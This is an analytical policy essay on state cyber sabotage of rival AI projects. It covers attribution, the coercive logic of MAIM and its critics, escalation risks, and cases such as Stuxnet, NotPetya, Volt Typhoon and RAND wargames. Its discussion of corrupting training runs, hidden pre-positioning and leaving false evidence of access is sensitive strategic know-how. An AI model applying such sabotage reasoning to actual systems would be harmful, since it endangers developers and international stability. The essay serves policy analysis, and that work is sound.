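One reason to think a victim can identify its attacker is that governments often know more than they can publish. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, argues that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, much of the significant cyber activity has been attributed. Rid and Buchanan think attackers can't count on staying anonymous if they cause serious harm, because even skilled attackers make mistakes.

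The attack on Sony Pictures supports this view. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a month, but some security experts doubted the claim because the published evidence was thin. The New York Times reported in 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. About two weeks after the Olympic attack, unnamed American officials told the Washington Post that Russia was responsible. The charges came more than two and a half years later.

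An intelligence agency might discover sabotage before the victim does. Rid and Buchanan note that an investigation sometimes starts with other intelligence rather than a technical fault. If the United States intercepted a Chinese discussion of a corrupted training run, it could warn the company while its engineers were still blaming the chips. This would be a much better way to detect clandestine sabotage than sifting through 80 failures a day, but it requires access to the right people or networks at the right time.

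China and the United States are harder to spy on than North Korea. Rid and Buchanan argue that technically capable states are better at uncovering others' operations but also better at hiding their own, so success in tracing attacks by weaker countries may not carry over. The evidence might also arrive too late to inform a decision. Three months was a reasonable time to investigate the incident at a Polish heat plant, but an American president who feared that China was about to take the lead in AI might feel unable to wait that long.

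Even evidence that arrives in time can be hard to use. If Washington intercepted Beijing's order for an attack, publishing it could make an accusation more credible, but it would also show Beijing which communications were insecure, and US intelligence might lose the source it needed to detect the next operation. If Washington kept the order secret, Beijing could deny involvement.

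## Can secret sabotage send a message or back a threat?

Secret sabotage can delay a rival that never learns of it, but it is a poor way to threaten one. A government that wants its rival to slow down or accept inspections has to tell the rival who is threatening it, what they want and how to avoid the harm. Making an operation hard to trace also makes it hard to interpret. Governments have still communicated through secret acts, and MAIM relies on rivals believing that others would sabotage them.

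### What a threat needs

For a threat to work, the rival must understand the demand. It must believe the state making the threat has the means to carry it out and would accept the consequences. It must also expect that state to hold back if the rival complies. Schelling illustrated this last requirement with someone who threatens to shoot if you take another step. You have a reason to stop only if you think you won't be shot if you do.

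A little algebra shows why the promise matters as much as the threat. Suppose one state demands that another limit an AI project, and let

- V be the value of the unlimited project to the state that owns it
- W be the value of the project within the limits
- D be the harm that sabotage would do
- p be the chance of sabotage if the owner refuses
- q be the chance of sabotage if the owner complies

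Refusing is worth V − pD and complying is worth W − qD, so the owner should comply if

(p − q)D > V − W

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner would lose 30 by accepting the limits and 50 from sabotage. If it expects an 80% chance of sabotage after refusing and a 10% chance after complying, complying reduces its expected loss from sabotage by 0.7 × 50 = 35. That is more than the 30 it would lose from the limits, so it should comply. If it expects a 40% chance of sabotage even after complying, the reduction is only 0.4 × 50 = 20, so it should refuse, even though the chance of sabotage after refusing is still 80%.

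Clandestine sabotage brings p and q closer together. A rival that can't tell sabotage from faulty chips also can't tell when the sabotage has stopped. The saboteur would also be tempted to continue after the rival complied, since the rival might never notice, and the rival knows this.

Sabotage that passes for a fault can't send a message, because the victim doesn't know that anyone acted. If a tenth of a cluster's chips fail, the company orders new ones without concluding that a foreign government objects to its research plans. If the attack is obvious and only its sponsor is hidden, the company knows that somebody meant to harm it. But if it has several enemies who want different things, it may not be able to tell what the attacker wants. The saboteur could privately claim responsibility and explain its demand, but it would then be confessing to the government most likely to retaliate.

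### Weapons that stop working once the rival understands them

Proving that you have a cyber weapon can make it useless, because the victim can then fix the software flaw it exploits. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy has seen it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons that may become useless once an opponent learns how they work. Its example is the alleged American campaign against North Korea's missiles. If the Americans merely claimed they could switch the missiles off, North Korea might not believe them, but if North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them.

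Academics had mostly assumed that states would therefore keep such weapons secret. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argues that revealing them can sometimes benefit a state in a long peacetime rivalry. The choice depends on whether the state has other ways to achieve the same effect and on how easily the rival could fix the weakness.

The United States had to choose whether to reveal that it could track Soviet submarines, as Long explains in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s it could track the submarines that carried nuclear missiles, but it kept this secret because it had no comparable source of warning and expected the Soviets to be able to respond. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, and the Soviets then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay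 in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track them and discussed it openly, even in testimony to Congress, because it had become confident that Soviet industry couldn't build truly quiet submarines, whatever the Soviets learned.

The next table applies Green and Long's two questions to AI. The answers are rough judgements.

| Means of sabotage | Would the attacker have alternatives? | How fast could the victim fix it? | Is it worth revealing? |
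|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one developer's training software | Perhaps not | Within days | No |
| One of several stolen staff accounts | Yes | Within hours | Cheap to lose, but proves little |
| A defect in chips already installed | Probably not | Months or longer | Only for a very important demand |
| The ability to cut a site's power | Often | Days to remove an intruder, much longer to stop relying on the grid | The best candidate |

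The methods that would best support a threat are therefore mostly physical, and they are also the most likely to hurt civilians or count as a use of force. Corrupting a training run through a software flaw is safer for the saboteur, but showing the victim how it was done would usually end the operation.

Deception can sometimes avoid the problem. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no sign of a Soviet system to counter them. A saboteur might similarly spoil a training run and leave false evidence of how it got in. This deception would be harder to sustain, because an AI developer can examine or rebuild its own systems, whereas Soviet engineers had no stealth aircraft to take apart.

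Even a successful demonstration might win only a temporary concession. Long warns that a rival can back down in a crisis, fix the weaknesses that were exposed and raise the dispute again two years later. If China showed that it could wreck an American training run and won a six-month pause, American developers would spend those six months improving their security. China would need a concession that was harder to reverse, such as a permanent inspection system, before it used up its access to American systems.

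A state can also reveal an operation after it is over, when it has less to lose. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials disclosing operations against Iran after an attack on Saudi oil facilities and the downing of an American drone, and against Russia after the 2018 midterm elections. Officials also publicised methods they were preparing to use against Russia's leaders if Russia interfered in the 2020 election. Publicising a threat like this makes it harder for a government to do nothing later, because everyone will see that it backed down.

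These disclosures can still be confusing. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. National Security Council officials told the paper they had no security concerns about the details, which suggested that the White House wanted Moscow to read them. Trump then called the story untrue and said publishing it was virtually treason, so Russian officials had to decide which part of the American government to believe.

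### Secret acts that rivals do understand

An operation can be secret from the public without being secret from its target. In March 1969 Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia and hid the campaign from the American public. North Vietnam could hardly miss the bombing, but it had reason to keep quiet because it denied having troops there. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication* (2017), cite this case against the common view that secret action is useless for signalling.

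They argue that rivals can understand the message in a covert act and take it seriously. Intelligence services watch for such acts and can notice when they grow or change. The acts are credible because they use up resources, could provoke escalation and could embarrass the leader who ordered them, all of which a bluffing leader would be less willing to accept. But a clear message can still fail to get its sender what it wants. After Nixon began secretly bombing Cambodia, his talks with North Vietnam dragged on for almost four years.

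Katagiri and Min, in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), provide more systematic evidence from a statistical analysis of more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. Physical actions did the most to change the White House's view of Soviet resolve, followed by private statements and then public ones, which were harder to pick out from the noise. This suggests that a visible act of sabotage, followed by a private explanation, might be more persuasive than a speech. But the documents come from a single crisis, in which both governments were watching each other closely and could see each other's tanks.

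Rivals sometimes protect each other's secrets. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. American leaders knew but said little about it, since publicity could have increased pressure to retaliate against the Soviet Union. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson says this kind of collusion can keep a war limited. He adds that it may also encourage states to intervene, because they expect their rivals not to expose them. The same expectation could encourage sabotage. If Washington thought Beijing would hide an attack on a Chinese AI company rather than admit it was vulnerable, Washington would have less reason to hold back.

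But private companies make this harder for the United States. An American developer might not tell its government about a failed training run, so a Chinese message sent that way might never reach the government. Or the company, its cloud provider or a security researcher might publish everything, turning a private warning into a public confrontation that neither government wanted. The Korean precedent involved pilots under military discipline, and their governments largely controlled what became public.

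### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state can also send a message it doesn't intend. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) adapts the security dilemma from international relations. In a security dilemma, one state arms itself for protection, its neighbour can't be sure of its motives and arms in response, and both end up less safe.

Buchanan argues that hacking creates an especially difficult version of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten another. An operation against a well-defended network can take months to prepare, so a state that might need access in a crisis has to get it beforehand. States also break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as to learn which attacks a rival is planning. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that American spies did this to Chinese military hackers. The victim can see that an intruder is able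 to read its files and may be able to change them, but it can't tell whether the intruder will stop at reading, and the intruder's government may not have decided.

A state that only wants to know how close its rival is to AGI has a serious problem, because its spying can look like preparation for sabotage. The best evidence is probably in the rival's test results, training logs and internal messages. Much of that is on or near the systems that control training, so a spy may end up with the access a saboteur would want. If China found American hackers in a Chinese developer's training cluster, it would have to consider that they were preparing to corrupt the next model. It might respond by preparing similar access to American projects, which would then look threatening to Washington.

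The intruder could avoid backups and any system that controls power or cooling, since access to those would help little in judging a model's quality. It could also copy files without trying to gain the permissions needed to change them. These choices might reassure a careful investigator, but hackers often need broad permissions just to move around a network, and an intruder with read-only access may later find a way to change files.

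### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, is the clearest recent case of intruders who seemed to want access for more than spying. Microsoft publicly described it in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies said the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam, which has important American military bases.

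The agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves for possible disruption. The choice of targets was important evidence. A small water utility has few secrets that would interest a foreign intelligence service, but disrupting many utilities could slow an American response to a war over Taiwan. Hackers had access to an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days, according to the security company Dragos. They took information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid. Copying such files is technically espionage, but the files would be most useful to someone planning a disruption.

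An AI developer could learn almost nothing from the clue that helped most with Volt Typhoon, which was the intruders' choice of target. A training cluster contains some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, so both a spy and a saboteur would have an obvious reason to break in.

China publicly denied responsibility and accused the United States of inventing the story. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the American delegation took them as a veiled admission and a warning about Taiwan, according to the newspaper's sources. The account comes from the American side, so the Chinese officials may have meant something else.

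If the Americans understood correctly, the meeting supports Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument, because China used a private remark to convey the meaning of an operation it denied in public. China may also have given up little by making the warning, because the United States had already exposed the campaign and removed malicious code from hundreds of routers that the hackers were using. China didn't have to demonstrate its access, since American investigators had done so.

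The warning was still an incomplete threat. Washington had good reason to believe in China's ability to do harm, but in the reported remarks China didn't say how much support for Taiwan would be too much, or offer to remove its remaining access if that support fell. Washington would have struggled to verify such an offer, because even investigators who can show that an intruder is present can't easily show that none is left. No public evidence links any later change in American policy on Taiwan to the warning.

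### MAIM as a deterrent

MAIM is meant to turn this kind of mutual vulnerability into restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state will not make an all-out bid for superintelligence if it knows that rivals are able and ready to spoil the project. They want that readiness to be common knowledge, so that each side knows about it and knows that the other does too. The escalation ladder is supposed to make the consequences of going further predictable.

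The same paper also recommends cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. Both traits help a state that wants to delay a rival but hinder one that wants to warn it. A state could announce its general readiness and keep its methods hidden, but the rival may then dismiss the claim as a bluff, a problem Green and Long describe.

Researchers at RAND criticised the proposal within days, in March 2025, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed in April with *Refining MAIM*. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so it does not object to strong measures. *Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against seven conditions drawn from older work on deterrence.

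| Condition for deterrence | MIRI's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | Doubtful, since it could advance in small steps |
| The other side can see the line being crossed | Doubtful from outside |
| The line is clear to everyone | No, because "destabilizing" AI projects have no precise definition |
| The threatening state is able to act | It can delay a project but probably not stop it |
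| It is willing to act | Questionable for open attacks, though gradual escalation may help |
| The threat outweighs what the rival would gain | Unlikely if the prize is world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Partly, and fear of losing a huge investment may help |

### Would the threat be strong enough?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a MAIM threat isn't credible. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to missile strikes but a weaker one to hacking, which might reach many sites through shared software. However, hacking would probably cause shorter delays than missile strikes would.

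Hendrycks and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that AI projects are easy to disrupt. They think powerful states could, for example, block the fragile supply chains for AI chips for months or years. That may be right, but blocking a supply chain differs from secretly corrupting a training run. It would be visible and affect the whole industry, and the state doing it could stop if the rival complied. It therefore meets the requirements of a threat better than secret sabotage does.

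MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which a rival gives up because it expects to fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it gives up because it expects to suffer even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. In two tabletop exercises mentioned in the MIRI essay, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Espionage, hacking and even physical strikes had not halted AI development in any game the essay's author had seen. The sample is small, as the author acknowledges, and players in a game risk nothing real, but the result fits the evidence that a cyber operation is likely to cause little delay.

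In the earlier example, the owner loses 50 if it is sabotaged. It might lose only 10 from a delay of a few weeks, which would reduce (p − q)D from 35 to 7. The owner would then ignore even a perfectly credible threat. To make the threat stronger, the saboteur would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers that much more dangerous.

Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argue that a state loses about as much by stopping an AI project as by having it wrecked, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply only to especially risky methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A state could then comply and keep the rest of its AI industry.

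Narrowing the demand is their best reply, because it reduces V − W, the owner's loss from complying, which matters as much as the strength of the threat. The threat worth 35 would fail if the owner would lose 80 by abandoning frontier AI altogether, but it would succeed if the owner would lose only 30 by accepting a ban on recursion. But a state that thinks recursion is the route to dominance may consider it the most valuable part of the project, in which case the narrower demand reduces its loss much less.

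Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would be useful even if the rival ignored it, because the rival would have to spend money and time on security. That seems right, but it is an argument for slowing the rival down, and it applies even to an empty threat. They add that a rival would confirm its hostile intentions if it refused all inspection and hardened its projects. That inference is weak, since a company may only be guarding against theft.

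### Where would the red line be?

MIRI mainly objects that fully automated AI research is too late a place to draw the line. Some experts think a recursion could proceed too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Even if it took months, as Hendrycks expects, it might have no clear starting point. AI systems could take over research one task at a time, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

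MIRI therefore proposes limits at an earlier stage, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the number gathered in one place. Outsiders can monitor a chip factory or a large data centre much more easily than a change in how researchers divide their work with AI. But these limits would require both countries to give up AI systems that might be harmless or useful, including much of what their companies are already building. MIRI accepts this loss because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that doubts this would probably reject such limits.

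Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid by hacking. They think continued talks could clarify the line. If talks failed, the rival would learn from a mild early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

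Ambiguity can deter, but the power grid is a weak example. China may have had no wish to cause a blackout in peacetime, and the warnings didn't stop it from preparing to cause one. Everyone also understands why a country would object to a national blackout, whereas a rival may sincerely fail to see why its new method of training AI is intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may change, but a threat made before then would still seem unreasonable to its target.

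An early act of sabotage could work as a warning only if the rival recognised it as sabotage and connected it with the activity the saboteur objected to. Quietly degrading a training run would meet neither condition. Shutting down a cluster for a day and privately explaining why would be much clearer, but it would cause little delay and the saboteur might lose its access to the rival's systems.

### Can rivals see enough to make the threat work?

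Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) that the United States and China can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Satellites and trade records reveal something about chips and data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm that matters as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts, and a rival's research may be spread over many companies and sites.

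The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Arnold adds that China would have a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so even evidence that it was behind would be hard to trust. Better spying might reduce these mistakes but create a problem close to Buchanan's dilemma, since spies could steal what they were sent to observe and their presence could look like preparation for an attack.

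Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that it comes from the race itself and not from MAIM. They are right that states would fear a rival's hidden progress without the proposal, but a doctrine of acting on that fear could still make each mistake more harmful. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect MAIM to lead to inspections and other verification, which would make progress easier to see. "Superintelligence Strategy", the original MAIM paper, says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand these measures.

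MIRI objects that this is circular. A state needs to know whether its rival has crossed the line before it can make a believable threat, but it needs the threat to get the inspections it would use to find out. The problem isn't fully circular, because ordinary espionage could provide enough information to start with, and a state could threaten to sabotage a rival's project simply because the rival refuses inspections. But MIRI is right that such a threat would have to cover projects that might be harmless.

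### Would MAIM encourage early attacks?

Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack on thin evidence. Mazarr adds that a state would escape the threat entirely if it reached superintelligence before anyone could stop it, which gives it a reason to hurry. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

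Under nuclear deterrence, each superpower could retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither had much to gain from striking first. MAIM makes waiting dangerous, because a state has to act before its rival finishes developing the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM depends on acting first, but argue that states would do so anyway. A known ladder of responses would at least let them start with a mild one and give the rival time to reconsider.

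The critics' warning is most convincing for missile strikes, because mistaken cyber sabotage does less harm. But governments would also make such mistakes more often with cyber sabotage. An escalation ladder that starts with deniable sabotage might give two nervous governments a justification for starting to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also overlooks the difference between expecting sabotage and endorsing it. If both governments publicly treated sabotage as a normal response to progress, each would have to prepare by gaining access to the other's projects long before any red line was crossed. Each would eventually discover some of its rival's access. Even a government that wanted MAIM to work would then have trouble telling whether its rival was maintaining the deterrent or about to attack.

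### Delay and coercion need different operations

Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and attribution on which nuclear deterrence depends. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither. They argue that a state sabotages a project because the project is dangerous, not to avenge an attack, and that the fear of losing the project can deter its owner whoever the saboteur is.

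Secret sabotage can deter by denial, because a developer that is almost certain to fail has little reason to begin, even if it can't name the state that would stop it. But a delay of a few weeks falls far short of making failure almost certain, and secrecy makes it harder for the developer to learn that its project is likely to fail. If it doesn't know it has been attacked, it may blame its engineers and try again, and if it does know, it may conclude that its method works and that it only needs better security.

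Coercion depends heavily on the victim knowing who the attacker is. The owner of an AI project can't negotiate with an unknown attacker, or believe a promise to stop from one that won't admit to the sabotage. If China and Russia were both sabotaging American projects, a concession to China might not end the attacks, and Washington might think China had broken its word.

| | Sabotage to delay | Sabotage to coerce |
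|---|---|---|
| Should the victim notice? | Preferably not | Yes |
| Should it know who did it? | No | Yes, at least in private |
| Does it need a demand? | No | Yes |
| When should it stop? | When the risk outweighs the delay | As soon as the victim complies |
| What does the saboteur gain? | Time | A change in the rival's policy |

A government might try to use one operation for both purposes. Suppose an American agency has been secretly corrupting a Chinese training run for a month, and the White House decides to use the sabotage as leverage for an agreement on automated AI research. To be believed, it would have to show Chinese officials something that only the saboteur could know. The Chinese could then find the damage, return to the last good checkpoint and close the way in. They would also know that American hackers had spent a month in their systems without mentioning any demand,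 and would find it harder to believe an American promise to stay out in future.

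## Would sabotage stay short of war?

A single cyber operation against an AI project would probably not start a war. Rival states have hacked one another for more than two decades, sometimes destructively, and no known war has begun over it. But few of those operations threatened anything the victim thought it needed to survive. A state that wanted a long delay would also have to attack repeatedly, which would give both sides more chances to escalate.

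### How rivals have reacted so far

In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* (2014), the political scientists Valeriano and Maness listed the publicly known cyber incidents between pairs of states with a history of hostility. They found 110 incidents from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of the 126 pairs. Most did little damage, and Valeriano and Maness concluded that rivals were holding back. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), which they wrote with Jensen, covers 192 operations from 2000 to 2014, and a 2019 paper by Valeriano and Jensen counts 272 by 2016. Rivals still seldom escalated, and they usually responded to a hack with something equally mild or not at all.

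Such lists leave out any operation that nobody discovered or that the victim kept secret. They also count many cases of spying and minor disruption, so they include far fewer cases of real sabotage than the totals suggest.

Valeriano and Jensen add that hacking can give leaders a way to respond without bombing anyone. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump approved air strikes, cancelled them at the last moment and let military hackers attack Iranian computer systems instead.

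In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on the United States that did comparable damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force after cyberattacks than after other attacks. American governments seem to have behaved similarly, since they have treated most cyberattacks as natural disasters or crimes, according to an exercise report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). But the survey measured ordinary Americans' views of hypothetical attacks, and a president who had just lost a frontier AI project might react differently.

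In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) attribute this restraint to the limits of cyber tools. A state that wants to retaliate by cyber means may lack suitable access to its rival's systems when it needs it. Even with access, the effects may be small or hard to predict, and using the access may ruin it as a source of intelligence. The alternative is a military response, which Borghard and Lonergan think leaders will rarely choose because cyberattacks seldom do enough harm to justify one.

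Their last point applies least well to AI, because how much harm a victim thinks it has suffered depends on what it has lost. The victim's leaders may consider a corrupted training run worse than a bombing if they think it made them lose the race to superintelligence, even though it kills nobody and causes no physical damage.

The victim can also respond late and against someone other than the attacker. In August 2012, about two years after Stuxnet was discovered, malicious software wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials blamed Iran. The motive is unclear. The attack may have been revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran had other quarrels with Saudi Arabia and had suffered a similar attack on its own oil industry that April. A researcher who looked only for quick Iranian retaliation against the United States or Israel would miss the Aramco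 attack.

### Can threats prevent an operation?

A government worried about sabotage could try to deter it, and an experimental game suggests that this might work better than many officials think. In real life, nobody can tell whether a threat prevented an attack or the attacker never planned one. Booth and Reddie (2026) address this problem in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* with a game called Tantalus. Players choose an action, then receive any threats from other players, and may change their minds before the action takes effect, so the researchers can see which attacks a threat stopped. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

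Players planning a cyber operation were as likely to back down as those planning a conventional attack. But players facing possible cyber operations made far fewer threats, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable. Threats to retaliate by cyber means were less persuasive than nuclear threats.

This is encouraging for a country that wants to protect its AI projects, but it should be read with some caution. A player in the game received a threat about a planned action, while a government has to warn its rival without knowing the rival's plans. A rival that expects to remain hidden also has less to fear. A public warning could still help by showing that the government wouldn't treat sabotage of a training run as ordinary spying.

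### Why AI could be different

Most past cyber operations were too small to show what a desperate government would do. Sulmeyer describes most publicly known cyber activity as tactical rather than strategic. If AI makes hacking more powerful, data on weaker hacking will be a poorer guide to how governments would act.

The past record also says more about single operations than about campaigns. Suppose that none of the 272 operations by 2016 led to war. A run of luck like that would happen about a quarter of the time even if each operation carried a 0.5% risk, since 0.995²⁷² is about 26%. That risk sounds small. But if a state carried out 30 such operations against a rival's AI developers, the chance that at least one of them led to war would be

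1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14%

The calculation treats every operation as equally dangerous and independent of the others. In a real campaign, later operations would probably be riskier, because the victim would be angrier and better at finding the culprit. But they could be safer if both governments got used to sabotage, as they have to spying.

Whether sabotage leads to war also depends on timing. The United States and China have hacked each other mostly in peacetime, when neither had to respond quickly. If an American developer found Chinese hackers in its training cluster during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might take the intrusion for the start of a war.

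### When sabotage fails

A government may turn to missiles if sabotage doesn't work well enough, because it has already decided that the rival's AI project is intolerable.

Iran's nuclear programme is the best example of sabotage failing to remove the motive for bombing, though it can also support a more hopeful reading. After Stuxnet, Iran expanded its enrichment. An explosion damaged the Natanz plant in July 2020 and a power failure hit it in April 2021, and Iran called both sabotage. In June 2025, after fifteen years of sabotage, Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites.

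But the bombing might have come much sooner without Stuxnet. According to Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (New York Times, 2012), one American aim was to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Iran. Sabotage may therefore have taken the place of war for several years, during which the United States negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement.

AI might leave less time for repeated sabotage. Iran needed many years to build up its enrichment, whereas a government that thinks its rival is six months from superintelligence may get only one or two attempts at sabotage before it has to choose between letting the rival succeed and using force. But bombing China or the United States would be much more dangerous than bombing Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. For most leaders, that is probably enough reason to stop at sabotage, even if it fails.

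A physical attack doesn't always lead to war either. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building. Israel said nothing publicly, partly to spare Syria's president a humiliation that might have forced him to respond, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018. An attack on an American data centre would be much harder to keep quiet, because satellites would photograph the site and customers would lose their service.

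### How the victim might respond

The victim may also respond by making its project harder to stop, as Iraq did after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. The reactor was poorly suited to producing nuclear weapons, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the attack. The bombing gave Iraq a stronger reason to want nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein then ordered a secret and much more determined programme to make them.

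An AI developer that discovered sabotage could react in similar ways, each with its own effect on the risk of war.

A state whose AI project was sabotaged could harden its systems. This would make further cyber sabotage less effective, which would be good for stability if the saboteur then gave up. But a saboteur determined to stop the project would have fewer mild options left, and would be more tempted to attack the project's computing cluster with missiles.

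A state targeted by sabotage could hide its AI work by moving it to secret sites or keeping test results off ordinary networks. Its rival would then see less and might assume the worst.

A company that expected another attack might skip safety tests and start its next training run early. If the saboteur mainly feared a badly controlled AI, the sabotage would have made that danger worse. The saboteur might also have less time before the next decision than it had before the sabotage.

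None of these reactions is certain. A company might just improve its backups and carry on, especially if the damage was small. But a saboteur should take the possible reactions into account, because even an operation that works perfectly may leave it facing a rival that is better protected, harder to observe and in more of a rush.

### Damage that spreads

Sabotage can also draw in countries that neither side meant to involve. The clearest example is NotPetya, Russia's attack on Ukraine in June 2017. The hackers hid malware in an update for tax software that many Ukrainian firms used. It spread by itself through company networks and scrambled the files on each computer. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying couldn't restore the files. Within hours it had spread through the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks in other countries.

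Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) gives these estimates of the losses:

| Victim | Country | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck, drugs | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain, building materials | France | $384 million |
| Maersk, shipping | Denmark | $300 million |
| Mondelez, food | United States | $188 million |

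Together these five companies lost about $2.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the White House's $10 billion estimate for the whole attack. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) traced the effects through supply chains and found that losses among the direct victims' customers made the total fall in profits four times as large. NotPetya even reached Russia, where it infected the state oil company Rosneft.

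Maersk nearly lost its whole network. The servers that recorded its users and their permissions were designed to copy one another, so the malware destroyed them all except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. An AI company whose backups all connect to its main network could also need luck to recover.

No Western government called NotPetya an act of war. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses from the attack because their policies excluded damage from hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that this exclusion didn't apply to a cyberattack on a company that wasn't involved in a military conflict. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, not international law, but this is another case in which very expensive damage wasn't treated as war.

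NotPetya's victims had some reason for restraint. Russia's target was plainly Ukraine, the losses were spread across many companies in several countries, and most of those companies were working again within weeks. A campaign against AI that got out of control could give its victims less reason for restraint. If an American operation against a Chinese developer spread through shared training software and damaged a French company's model, France might see it as an American attempt to keep Europe behind.

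However, malware can spread without doing much harm. Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers but damaged only equipment with the specific configuration it was written to attack. NotPetya's makers did not limit its damage in this way. A saboteur who wanted to stay short of war would have to restrict what the code did as well as where it went, and would need detailed knowledge of the target. That takes time, so a government in a hurry may be more likely to do indiscriminate damage.

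### What players did in American exercises

No AI project is known to have been attacked in this way, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. RAND has run several exercises in which mostly American players advise the president during an AI crisis.

RAND ran the game Two Moonshots six times, and Predd, Chessen and Smith reported on it in October 2025. The players first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company told the government that it had passed what it considered a test for AGI, and asked for help. The players had to decide whether to believe each claim.

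The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but endanger stability with China. Players who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many also proposed ordinary ways to speed up AI development, such as more investment and looser energy rules.

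The Cyber Surprise exercise came closer to sabotage. RAND held six sessions of it in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of RAND's report. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has a powerful AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappear. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but isn't conclusive.

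Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it was gone, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", while admitting that they knew little about what LING MAO could do or even how advanced comparable American models were.

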